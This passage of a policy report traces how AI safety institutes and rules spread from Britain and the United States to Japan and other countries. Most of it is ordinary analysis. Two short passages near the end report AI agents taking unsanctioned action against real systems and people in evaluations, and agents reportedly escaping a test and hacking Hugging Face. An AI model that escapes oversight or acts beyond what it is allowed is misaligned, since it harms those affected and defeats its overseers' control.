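Japan published its guidelines in April 2024, late enough to draw on NIST's work, and Yoshinaga confirms that they did. But they also drew on British security guidelines, the EU's AI Act and ethics guidelines, and material from at least seven international bodies. With so many sources, the guidelines would be hard to attribute to any one government. The expert commission that prepared them also included companies.

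Crosswalks can still give the United States some influence. Ten countries need 45 crosswalks to match every framework to every other, but only nine if one of the frameworks is NIST's and the other nine countries match theirs to it. Each new crosswalk then makes the American framework more useful to the next country and to companies that operate in several of them, which is a reason to use American terms even if the US government never asks. A crosswalk can also hide differences, because it may list accountability under two frameworks when only one calls for evidence of it.

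### Does European regulation spread by itself?

If the EU can change AI practice worldwide through the size of its market, some of what looks like American influence may be European. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted a Brussels effect for parts of the AI Act. They thought a separate version for other markets would be expensive if a company had to change a basic feature early in development and then maintain both versions. They thought the effect might extend to general-purpose models, which the draft law did not yet specifically cover.

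They considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would probably not pass stricter laws than the EU. They were right about federal law, but a country can supply the wording for other countries' laws without having strict laws itself. Wording from the White House reached recital 110 through a drafting process, without market pressure.

Later writers disagree about whether companies can follow European rules only in Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that they often can. The EU's data protection law made companies rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and after that they saved nothing by keeping a weaker version for other countries. With AI, a company can offer the same trained model everywhere but give European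 customers full documentation and other customers the minimum. Christoph says the most advanced models may be an exception, because European rules might eventually require changes to the model itself.

Iradukunda (2025) argues that companies that sign the European code will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and adapting a model for each market would be expensive.

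Each side is right about different parts of the code. A company cannot usefully protect its model weights in Europe alone, because a thief needs only one copy. Testing also tends to spread, because a developer that discovers a dangerous capability knows about it in every market. The developer could still withhold the model from Europe alone, however. Incident reports are easy to confine, because they go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Security should therefore spread furthest of the three practices in the table, and incident reporting least.

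It is harder to establish whether the code has changed what companies do outside Europe. Several companies had published safety frameworks almost two years before the Commission released it, so finding the same practice in California and in the code doesn't show that Brussels caused it. A convincing case would involve a company that had resisted a measure and adopted it worldwide only after August 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the code might indicate the norms that will shape global expectations, but that was a forecast. Anderljung, another forecaster, later became one of the vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter. If the prediction comes true, it will be partly because he helped write a text that other countries could use.

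Some evidence suggests that other governments have copied the EU's laws, but mostly their vocabulary. Schwab and colleagues trace the regulatory concept of "general-purpose AI" to the AI Act. But in their sample of twenty jurisdictions, which excludes the United States and China, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. They also cite a comparison of California's SB 53 with the AI Act, which found that the state law's two central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct European counterpart. California, where many of the leading developers are, instead took its threshold from a cancelled American order.

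## Tracing decisions in Japan's advisory councils

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step and asking which explanation predicts each step. It can help show why officials followed a foreign example, which shared wording cannot show. Japan is a good place to try it because the government relies on advisory councils, publishes their minutes, and has a long record of responding to American pressure.

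If American pressure led Japan to found an AI safety institute, officials of the two countries must have been in touch before Japan decided. Political scientists call such a requirement a hoop test, and they reject an explanation that fails it. Passing this one proves little, because the two governments are always in touch. An American letter asking Japan to found an institute would be a smoking gun, evidence that nearly settles the question. Failing to find one would settle much less, because governments rarely publish such letters.

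Three explanations are worth testing on Japan's AI policy since 2023.

| Explanation | Who asks first | Timing | What Japan adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| American or British pressure | Foreign officials | Soon after they meet Japanese officials | Bodies and rules that foreigners can check |
| Japan's wish to lead through the G7 | The prime minister and diplomats | Around G7 deadlines in 2023 | Texts that others can sign, and domestic rules to match |
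| Domestic demand | Ministries, the ruling party or companies | After complaints or lobbying at home | Money for computing, and light rules under existing agencies |

More than one of these can be true. Emulation of Britain or the United States is also possible.

### A council and its first summary

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the AI Strategy Council on 9 May 2023 at a meeting with six young business leaders and experts, according to Jiji Press's *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). The council first met two days later, just over a week before Japan hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima.

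The council had eight members. Four were academics, including the chair, Yutaka Matsuo. Three ran companies: Sony's research arm, the cloud provider Sakura Internet, and Cork, an agency for manga artists and writers. The eighth was a lawyer. None represented a foreign company or government.

The Japanese Cabinet Office's minutes of that 40-minute meeting, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), summarise opinions without naming the speakers. One member wanted to deal with AI's risks through non-binding rules as far as possible. Another thought that well-designed binding rules could help companies by making the law more predictable. A third was more worried about the 4.7 trillion yen Japan was losing each year on trade in digital services. Kishida closed by saying that Japan, as G7 chair, had to lead in making international rules.

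The council published its *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, which it had drafted with a team of ministry officials, only 15 days later. It advised the government to lead on international rules, apply existing laws first, and revise its existing guidelines. Where those fell short, it advised officials to look at what other countries were doing.

The full Japanese version lists seven risks: leaks of confidential or personal information, crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, misuse in schools, copyright infringement and unemployment. It does not list loss of control over an AI system, which appeared in the American companies' commitments two months later. The council also treated failing to use AI as a risk, and said Japan was badly short of computing power.

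An annex describes policy in the United States, Britain, the EU, Italy, Germany, France and China. It covers Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, China's draft rule requiring official review before a service launches, and an American draft principle against excessive regulation. The council concluded from these policies that people in both Europe and America wanted to rely on existing law where possible and avoid holding back innovation. Several members had wanted something similar at the first meeting, so the foreign examples probably supported a view they already held.

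The G7 summit explains the hurry and the emphasis on international rules. Domestic demand better explains the advice on computing power and the preference for existing law. All of these can be explained without American pressure.

### One set of guidelines from two ministries

Japan's communications ministry issued AI guidelines for developers in 2017 and for users in 2019, and the economy ministry, METI, added its own in January 2022. In June 2023 the council told the two ministries to merge and update these guidelines, according to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*. The ministries had an outline by September and a draft by December, and they completed the final version, the AI Guidelines for Business, in April 2024.

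CSIS traces the decision to keep the guidelines non-binding to METI's earlier guidelines from 2022, which came out before ChatGPT and before Japan's year as G7 chair. METI's minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told the council in November 2023 that he did not want uniform rules imposed in advance. So domestic preferences explain why the guidelines are non-binding.

The G7 had more influence on the content and timing of the guidelines. The ministries presented each stage of the guidelines to the council alongside a report on the Hiroshima AI Process, and the guidelines built on the results of that process. Chizuru Suga, a METI official who worked on the guidelines, said at a roundtable held by the Japan Economic Foundation in April 2024 that chairing the G7 had also given Japan an overview of how other countries were experimenting with regulation. The ministries also put more than 100 experts on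 a mailing list to discuss the risks. Suga thought that, for a country with few cutting-edge companies, Japan had gathered information well.

In November 2023, a council member pointed out that the Hiroshima process and the British summit were about very advanced, high-risk AI, while the Japanese guidelines covered a much broader range. The final guidelines kept that range, so Japan did not simply import the G7's approach. This fits Acharya's account of local actors adapting a foreign idea, except that Japan had also helped to write the foreign text.

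### Six weeks to an institute

Japan decided to found a safety institute much more quickly. Britain and the United States had announced institutes by the time the British summit ended on 2 November 2023. When the council met five days later, one member remarked on how quickly other countries were moving and wanted Japan to go further than its May summary. A senior aide to Kishida agreed, mentioned the new American executive order, and asked for another meeting before the end of the year. The Cabinet Office minutes contain no proposal for an institute.

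A week later, ministers from Japan and the United States met in San Francisco. They included Gina Raimondo, whose department was setting up the American institute, so this was an obvious opportunity to ask Japan for one too. But in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Japan-U.S. Economic Policy Consultative Committee* (2023), the ministers only planned a crosswalk between the two countries' AI guidelines, led by the US standards agency NIST and Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). CSIS describes both agencies as "partner AISIs", or AI safety institutes, but the statement doesn't mention any such institute, and Japan didn't have one yet.

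The earliest proposal in the public documents came on 14 December from the digital policy group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). In its urgent appeal, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), the group praised the Hiroshima process but warned that the world was already looking beyond rule-making. It cited the British summit, the British and American institutes, the American executive order, and guidelines on secure AI issued by agencies from 18 countries. The group wanted Japan to quickly create an institute with experts from several ministries that would work closely with the British and American ones.

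Kishida announced the institute a week later, at the end of a 25-minute council meeting. It wasn't on the published agenda, and the Cabinet Office's minutes contain no discussion of it. Kishida said that Britain and the United States had founded bodies to research AI safety, and that Japan needed one that could work with them. The decision seems to have been made outside the council and only announced there. However, the minutes give only the main opinions, so members may have discussed the plan elsewhere.

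The institute opened on 14 February 2024 inside the IPA, the agency that was working on the crosswalk with NIST. Its director, Akiko Murakami, was a former IBM researcher who kept her job at an insurance company. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, she said at the first meeting with the ministries involved that Japan would learn from the countries that were ahead and then take the lead.

Emulation explains this decision best. Japan acted within weeks of the British and American announcements, long before either institute could have shown results. In slides from the institute's early months, the Cabinet Office wrote that Japan founded it "like" the United States and Britain. The name also suggests emulation. The LDP had proposed an *AI anzen kenkyūjo*, ordinary Japanese for an AI safety research institute, but the government spelled out the English words "AI Safety Institute" in Japanese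 characters.

Domestic demand mattered too, but it came from politicians rather than industry. The business leaders on the council had been asking for computing power, data and trained staff, and the government had just set aside about 300 billion yen for AI in a supplementary budget. Nothing in the minutes suggests they wanted a safety institute. The LDP group did want one, but its reasons were mostly about what other countries had done. A week is very little time to plan an institute, so officials may already have been working on it when the LDP group published its appeal.

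Japan's wish to lead is harder to rule out. Its year as G7 chair was about to end, and CSIS sees the quick announcement as a sign of Japan's interest in shaping international standards. Having one of the first institutes would have helped with that. But the Hiroshima code is addressed to companies and gave governments no particular reason to found testing bodies.

### No request on record

There is no direct evidence that the United States or Britain asked Japan to found the institute. The council minutes, the LDP appeal, the ministers' joint statement and Kishida's announcement contain no such request.

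The more likely a request would have been to leave a public trace, the more strongly the lack of one counts against pressure. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that there was pressure. If a request would have shown up in public documents one time in five, finding nothing only lowers that probability to about 44%. If it would have shown up three times in five, the probability falls to about 29%.

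The higher figure may be more realistic for Japan. In the trade disputes, American pressure worked best when a Japanese faction already wanted the same thing, and that faction had good reason to mention the pressure. The LDP group and Kishida would have had the same reason in December 2023. They talked about foreign examples instead, though a threat would have been a stronger argument against a reluctant ministry. But an institute inside an existing agency took little away from anyone, so there may have been no reluctant ministry and no need for that argument.

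A friendly suggestion would be harder to detect than a threat. Raimondo could have raised the idea over lunch in San Francisco, and Japanese officials could have agreed without thinking of it as pressure. The best sources of evidence for such a suggestion would be diplomatic records, parliamentary debates and interviews with the officials who drafted Kishida's remarks.

### How the institute describes its own origin

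The institute has told the story of its founding several times, and the British part has gradually disappeared.

| Date of presentation | What the heading credits | British summit on the timeline? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (Japanese) | Nothing in particular | Yes |
| June 2025 (English) | Hiroshima process and British summit | Yes |
| August 2025 (Japanese) | Hiroshima process and AI safety summit | No |
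| July 2026 (English and Japanese) | Hiroshima process | No |

The earliest of these, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024), lists the British summit between the Hiroshima code and Kishida's announcement. AISI Japan's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2025) still includes the summit, and its heading gives the summit and Hiroshima equal credit. By August 2025, the summit was gone from the Japanese timeline but was still in the heading. In AISI Japan's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026), only Hiroshima remains. The Japanese version from the same month still has a footnote linking to the British government's page on the summit, although nothing on the slide now refers to it.

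The footnote shows that someone edited an older slide, but not why. The institute may have wanted a story centered more on Japan, or it may have needed room. The 2026 timeline includes four events from after February 2024, among them the launch of a group of countries supporting the Hiroshima process and the passage of Japan's AI law. These events cannot have caused the institute's founding, which suggests that the slide is now more an overview of Japanese AI policy than a history of the institute.

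The emphasis on the Hiroshima process also dates back to at least May 2024, when Kishida opened his video message to the Seoul summit with it and described the summit's work as complementary to it. This was unsurprising, since he had launched the process himself.

Official histories like these are better evidence of how an institution wants to look when it publishes them than of why it exists, especially when their writers weren't involved in the decision. The LDP appeal and Kishida's remarks both point to the British and American institutes, and they deserve more weight than a slide from 2026 because they come from the week of the decision. But they were also meant to persuade, and an LDP politician who wanted an institute for other reasons might still have found it useful to say that Japan was falling behind.

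### From proposed duties to a law without penalties

For a while Japan looked likely to regulate advanced AI. In February 2024 an LDP team outlined a bill that would make developers of the most advanced systems notify and report to the government. A Cabinet Office white paper in May also recommended rules for large models. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes Japan at that point as moving in parallel with the United States and the EU.

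CSIS thinks the LDP was probably less worried about risks within Japan than about other countries criticising Japan for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused problems around the world. This kind of foreign influence requires no foreign request, but it depends on other countries continuing to regulate.

Kishida opened a study group on the subject in August 2024. According to Jiji Press, he asked it to consider whether Japan needed a law, and to follow international guidelines while keeping the rules flexible. Matsuo chaired this group as well as the council, with Murakami as deputy chair. Murakami had said at the April roundtable that guidelines were better than a law because the government could update them as the technology changed. The other members included representatives of Japan's software and deep learning associations, a researcher from Fujitsu and a consumer adviser.

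The group discussed a draft of its interim report with the council on 26 December 2024, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. Ichikawa (2025) dates the final version to February 2025, the month the cabinet sent its bill to parliament. The AI Promotion Act passed on 28 May. It creates a headquarters for AI strategy within the government and gives companies a duty to cooperate with the authorities. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance, but the act contains no penalties.

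The Trump administration can't have ordered this design, since the draft report was ready 25 days before it took office. Japanese officials could still have anticipated a change after the November election. If the LDP had mostly feared looking lax next to the United States, Trump's win made a strict law less necessary.

Domestic demand is a simpler explanation. The act continues an approach that METI settled on three years earlier, and industry was well represented in the study group. The government was also more worried about companies using too little AI than too much. In a government survey cited in *Japan's unusual approach to AI policy* (Transformer), 23.7% of Japanese companies planned to use AI proactively, compared with 39.2% in the United States and 48.5% in China.

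In Japan, a law without penalties may be more than nominal adoption. Kyoko Yoshinaga, a legal scholar who helped METI draft its guidelines, told Transformer that Japanese companies often obey the government even when they don't legally have to. They have usually had a say in the rules, and a scandal can badly damage their reputation. If Yoshinaga is right, a Japanese ministry guideline could change more behaviour than a weakly enforced law elsewhere.

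This is plausible for large Japanese companies, although Yoshinaga offers no figures on compliance. CSIS accepts the general point but adds that guidelines often don't reach smaller businesses and that malicious users will ignore them. The bigger problem for AI safety is that most developers of the strongest models are foreign. One council member raised this in November 2023, noting that the Japanese branches of foreign companies largely do what their head offices want. The member thought Japan might eventually need a law to get enough transparency from these companies.

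### Does the institute have a strategy of its own?

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong argues that Japan is "nowhere close" to having a real strategy for AI safety. Ajay, who wrote it, is a research engineer at a Tokyo startup that works under contract for Japan's AI safety institute and the Cabinet Office. Ajay's complaint is roughly that an institute founded because other countries had one may struggle to decide what it is for. Singapore has specialised in verifying AI systems, and South Korea's institute tests the country's own foundation models every six months. Japan, in Ajay's view, has a rigid research agenda, too much red tape and little presence at international events. Ajay asks whether Japan is willing to remain at the "diplomatic and technological behest" of Britain and the United States.

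Ajay has seen the institute's work firsthand, but only for about two months, and a contractor may notice the bureaucracy more than the results. The post also gives few details about what the institute has tried to do. AISI Japan is not known to have replied publicly.

The institute's publications suggest that it may be starting to develop a speciality. It has working groups on AI in healthcare and robotics, where Japanese industry has experience, and a "map" of AI safety activities that it hopes other countries will use. By July 2026 it had also made building international consensus one of its three main roles. But it covers so many other subjects that it is hard to tell which are its priorities.

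In December 2025, a Liberal Democratic Party committee proposed a more ambitious role for the institute, in which developers around the world would commission it to test their most advanced models before release. The committee also wanted stronger cybersecurity testing, a network that included developing countries, and an AI summit in Japan. So the institute's supporters had published goals for it months before Ajay's criticism. But reaching the main goal would require foreign companies to hand over their models, and the committee's benchmark for the improved institute was its British counterpart.

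## Comparing AI safety institutes and the rules around them

When Japanese politicians proposed a stronger safety institute in 2025, they used the British one as their benchmark. The British institute can test models and publish its findings, but it has no legal power over the companies that build them. This makes nominal adoption harder to recognise, because an institute without legal powers may be a faithful copy of the British one. A fairer test is whether the copies got the staff, money and access to models that made the original useful. It also matters whether any government later gave its institute the authority to act on a bad result.

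### The British and American originals

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the new body three jobs: testing advanced models, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. It also says the institute "is not a regulator". The institute would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

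The British government wanted its own testers because the companies that built advanced models did most of the testing, and nobody outside could check the results. Some tests also needed sensitive national security knowledge that only a government had. Britain had announced a taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and the taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. But the institute depended on companies for access to models. The leading developers had pledged priority access to the taskforce, and the government could say only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. Even so, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that the institute had tested five models by June 2024.

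The United States announced its own institute during the same summit. According to the US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), it would belong to the standards agency NIST, help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and work with allies' institutes. It also relied on companies' consent. CSIS quotes its director, Elizabeth Kelly, as saying that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. Congress had not authorised the institute by statute, and in October 2024 companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI urged it to do so.

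*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) notes that people usually credit Britain with the idea of an AI safety institute. The paper puts the American institute's funding at $10 million for 2024–25, with about a dozen staff. CSIS's sources put the British budget at about £50 million ($65 million) a year, more than six times as much. A government that wanted to copy the best-developed institute would have copied Britain's. The United States could still have pressed other governments to adopt the British design, but their use of it is poor evidence of American influence.

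### What seven other governments built

The table compares six national governments and the EU. The budgets date from 2022 to 2024 and come from Araujo and colleagues. Most of the other entries draw on CSIS and on Schwab and colleagues, whose mapping of AI rules runs to July 2026.

| Government | Legal basis | Host body | Budget | Tasks | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Regulation, codes of practice, testing | Legal right, backed by fines |
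| Japan | Government decision | IPA, a technology agency | Unclear | Testing, guidelines | By agreement with companies |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, but the institute's mandate is unsettled | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | Unclear | Research, testing of domestic models | Still being settled |
| Singapore | Designation of an existing centre | Nanyang Technological University | $37 million in 2022 | Research, testing tools | No binding duty on companies |
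| Canada | Government strategy | Work divided between two bodies | C$50 million over an unstated period | Research, testing | By agreement with companies |
| India | Government policy | Unclear | Unclear | Evaluation, advice | No binding duty on companies |
| Kenya | None yet; a bill is before parliament | None | None | None yet | None |

Several features of the institutes are clearly copies. Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. They suggest that this may be the first type of AI governance institution that several governments adopted in a similar form. CSIS reviewed the network members' plans and found that most intended to perform the same seven of nine possible functions, such as testing systems and publishing guidelines. Only the EU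 would investigate companies for breaking rules.

Funding varied more. CSIS found that most annual budgets were around $10 million and that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. Canada's C$50 million, about US$36 million, would be roughly US$7 million a year if spread over five years. So the typical copy had about as much funding as the American institute and much less than the British one. A small budget limits what an institute can do, because AI companies compete for the same specialists and can pay them more.

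Governments mostly fitted their new institutes into existing structures. Singapore came closest to just relabelling an existing body, since it designated a university centre that it had funded in 2022. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre's work had changed. But Singapore already had relevant work to build on, having launched its AI Verify testing framework before Britain had an institute, and CSIS credits the Singaporean institute with a newer toolkit for testing language models.

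South Korea regularly tests its own foundation models, which is unusual because few countries have such models. Haggard and McKinney (2026) explain in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* that South Korea is training frontier-scale models in Korean, while nearly all methods for evaluating models were developed in English. Testing domestic models probably also makes the institute less dependent on the goodwill of American companies. In August 2026, though, the science ministry was still working out what the institute would do under the AI Basic Act, which had been in force since January.

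The EU AI Office is not really a copy, because the EU began designing an institution to govern AI in 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, and the office's powers come from the AI Act. A unit within it, for which officials planned about 50 staff, does the work of a safety institute. The office also has a legal right to access models. *AI Safety Institutes*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that voluntary access may not be enough elsewhere. Companies often let testers use a model only through its ordinary interface, but a thorough test may require access to its internal workings or to a version from before the final stage of training.

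In June 2024, before India had an AI safety institute, Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued for creating one. They said it would provide expertise, would keep India involved in international discussions, and could help "counteract burdensome regulation". An institute could provide the last two benefits without testing anything. India has since set one up, without enforcement powers.

Kenya, by contrast, has a bill that would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and impose mandatory duties on developers, but it appears to have no dedicated safety institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reported that no African country had one in 2025, and Schwab and colleagues record none in Kenya a year later.

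Groups outside American influence also copied the idea of an institute. Araujo and colleagues describe a Chinese AI Safety Network that in September 2024 had a website in English but none in Chinese, and showed little sign of government involvement. Its founders seem to have had a foreign audience in mind, and American pressure is unlikely to explain its creation.

### How the network formed

Governments began with agreements between pairs of institutes. On the day the British institute opened, the United States and Singapore agreed to partner with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In April 2024 the American and British institutes signed a memorandum to work together, and Britain made similar arrangements with Canada and France.

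Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced the wider network at the Seoul summit that May. The U.S. Department of Commerce opened it to AI safety institutes and "other government-backed scientific offices focused on AI safety", so a government could join without creating a new body. For the first meeting, in San Francisco in November, each member was likewise invited to send technical experts from its safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024).

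These terms required no minimum budget or staff and no legal powers. CSIS suggested that future applicants be required to show some minimum expertise, which implies that the network did not already require it. In the earlier illustration of a ministry with a veto, a sponsor that could not threaten much got a longer list of members by checking less closely. The United States offered membership rather than making threats, but loose terms helped it in the same way, because a larger network made American leadership look more substantial.

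The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Germany and Italy had signed the statement of intent in Seoul but were not founding members, while Kenya was a founding member without having signed. Comparing this list with the institutes that Schwab and colleagues found in 2026 shows whether membership or an institute came first.

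| Order of events | Governments |
|---|---|
| Announced an institute by the end of the Seoul summit, then joined | United States, Britain, EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea |
| Announced a similar testing programme the same month, then joined | France |
| Joined, then set up an institute | Australia |
| Joined, with no institute by July 2026 | Kenya |
| Set up an institute without being a founding member | Germany, India, Switzerland |

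Joining the network therefore cannot explain why most members decided to have an institute. The prospect of a network may have encouraged South Korea, which announced its plans at the Seoul summit. Australia is the most likely example of a government that joined first and then felt obliged to create an institute, but it is only one case, and Germany, India and Switzerland built institutes without that obligation.

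### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues examined what twenty jurisdictions require of AI developers, which a comparison of institutes does not show. None of the twenty has a developer of the most advanced models, but all matter as markets or rule-makers: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, the EU, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The researchers chose them partly for regional spread and partly because they could read the languages, so the results may not hold for other countries.

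Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers worked through laws, official guidelines, strategies and bills, and found 101 that dealt specifically with general-purpose AI. They usually treated each relevant section of a document as one provision and sorted the provisions into four areas:

- assessing risks to whole sectors or societies
- evaluating models and checking claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
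- reporting serious incidents

The researchers coded each document's legal status separately from the strength of its wording, because a guideline can use the word "must" without binding anyone. If a completed search found nothing in one of the areas, they recorded a confirmed absence. They ended up with 587 records, 382 of provisions and 205 of absences. They extracted most of these with help from an AI model and checked each against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

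Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments have converged on the form of AI governance but not on its legal force. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU (26) and Brazil (18) account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, although EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany.

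The gap is widest in evaluation, which is what safety institutes do. The researchers found 136 provisions on it in sixteen jurisdictions, and only six of them, about 4%, are binding. Two of the six set up evaluation bodies without requiring anyone to evaluate anything. One has the EU AI Office assess certain systems before they go on sale, and another requires audits of AI in Brazilian courts. The remaining two apply to the companies that build models: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. (In their abstract, Schwab and colleagues credit only the EU with such a duty, which is hard to reconcile with their own count.)

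Most of the 136 provisions also demand little. Ninety let organisations assess themselves, while thirty allow or require an independent assessor. The provisions typically name a type of test without defining what counts as passing. Only two documents, one from the EU and one from the British institute, call for testing how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which is the obvious thing to measure when the concern is help with biological weapons.

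Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The other ten are in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. In July 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people nineteen times over ten evaluation runs. It could publish these findings but could not compel a developer to change a model in response.

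Governments without binding rules use different substitutes. Britain, Japan and Canada test models themselves, with the developers' agreement. Singapore and India publish testing methods and leave others to apply them. Australia and the United Arab Emirates work through bodies that already have leverage over others, such as government purchasers and financial supervisors.

These substitutes can be stronger than their legal status suggests. Yoshinaga's point that Japanese companies obey ministries also came up in the researchers' interviews, and a 2026 guideline makes testing a condition of selling generative AI to the Japanese government. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. So the 22% probably understates the pressure on companies, though least for foreign developers, who answer to few of these authorities unless they want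 a government contract.

Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They also count each section once, so a long guideline can outweigh a short law.

### Empty copies or a first stage?

A sceptic could say that many of these institutes are adoptions in name only. Governments wanted to resemble or please the leading states, and an institute without powers was an easy way to do so. Kenya's membership of the network fits this view, as do the diplomatic reasons for an Indian institute. But the lack of enforcement powers is weak evidence for it, since the two original institutes had none either.

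On a more charitable reading, governments are learning to test models before they decide what to require. From the start, ministers described the British institute as a first step that would inform later regulation. Schwab and colleagues see the same pattern in Britain, Canada, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the EU, which build capacity first and defer obligations. They count 23 evaluation provisions that create institutes, toolkits or programmes without requiring any tests.

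Their mapping, however, describes a single moment, so it cannot show that one stage leads to the next. So far, the dates give little evidence that it does. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had all announced institutes by the end of the Seoul summit. More than two years later, only South Korea of the five legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A Canadian expert told the researchers not to expect a general AI law in Canada. All twelve of Britain's binding provisions are in laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to a developer of general-purpose models.

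Most of the governments drafting the strictest duties don't have AI safety institutes. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all written bills with mandatory duties for developers, and none of them has an evaluation body in the mapping. The EU has both a law and an evaluation body, but it wrote the law first. If testing capacity usually led to regulation, we would expect the countries with institutes to be writing such bills.

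The two readings predict different things for the next few years.

| What to watch | If adoption was nominal | If capacity comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and staff | Flat, or falling once leading states lose interest | Growing as models become harder to test |
| Access to models | Still at the companies' discretion | A legal right to test before release |
| Test results | No agreed standard and no consequences | A published standard, and a regulator that can act on failures |
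| South Korea's institute | Remains advisory | Gets a formal role under the AI Basic Act |

The first evidence may come from budgets. Japan's cabinet adopted a plan in December 2025 to expand its institute, and Canada promised the same for its renamed institute in its 2026 strategy. These promises slightly favour the second reading, but governments could also fund institutes generously for years and never regulate. CSIS compared AI safety institutes to the American agency that crash-tests cars, whose star ratings manufacturers use in their advertising. Companies have good reason to support a body that can vouch for their products but can't stop a sale. The result would be working institutes and no duties, which currently describes Britain, Canada and Japan better than either reading does.

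None of this shows why governments made these choices. The mapping leaves out the United States and China, the two most likely sources of pressure, and contains no record of threats, offers or contacts between officials. It also excludes national security measures, which are often secret. Its categories come partly from EU and G7 texts, so it is especially likely to detect similarities that result from governments borrowing from those texts.

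Haggard and McKinney are more confident about South Korea and Japan. They argue that any convergence between the two countries' approaches is "chosen rather than imposed". Their evidence is that both countries' institutes belong to the international network and that South Korea's decrees match California's law on some points. But the network was an American initiative, and matching rules don't show why officials adopted them. Their practical advice is more useful. Both former American diplomats, they expect Seoul and Tokyo to resist safety proposals that look like foreign regulation, but to welcome the same proposals as a way to make Korean and Japanese AI easier to export. That fits Schoppa's findings on the trade disputes.

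## What happened abroad when the United States changed its position

In May 2024 the US government was recruiting members for a network of AI safety institutes. Eight months later a new administration revoked the executive order behind its predecessor's AI safety policy, and in February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement at the Paris summit. If American pressure had been sustaining other countries' institutes, they should have begun to lose funding or purpose. The decline should have sped up once the United States started pressing the other way, as it did openly in New Delhi in February 2026 and at the G20 that September.

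One of the experiment's flaws is that the United States only partly reversed its position. It kept its own institute, stayed in the network and still tests some new models before release. A foreign government that keeps testing models is therefore doing what the United States does, even if the United States no longer recommends it.

Commercial competition changed at the same time. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes American companies pursuing the most advanced models while China spreads cheaper, open ones abroad. Other governments wanted a share of the investment and would have had reason to regulate developers lightly whoever was in the White House. The two causes are also linked. According to The Indian Express, Vivek Chilukuri, a fellow at a Washington think tank, said that China's progress had made the administration keener to keep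 other countries "within the American tech ecosystem".

Mark Carney became Canada's prime minister in 2025 and Andy Burnham became Britain's in July 2026, so a new policy in either country may reflect the change of leader rather than the change in the US position.

The biggest disturbance came in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and hacked the software repository Hugging Face, that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models, and that a former Anthropic researcher warned in September that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These events gave every government a new reason to care about safety.

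The clearest period to study therefore runs from February 2025 to June 2026, when competition for investment and the change in Washington both pushed against safety institutes. It would be hard to tell which had caused any decline in the institutes, but if they survived or grew, neither pressure was strong enough to stop them.

### New names and the work behind them

According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The American body has since changed its name again. The network linking the institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

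| Body | Name in late 2026 | Money in 2024 | Money in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
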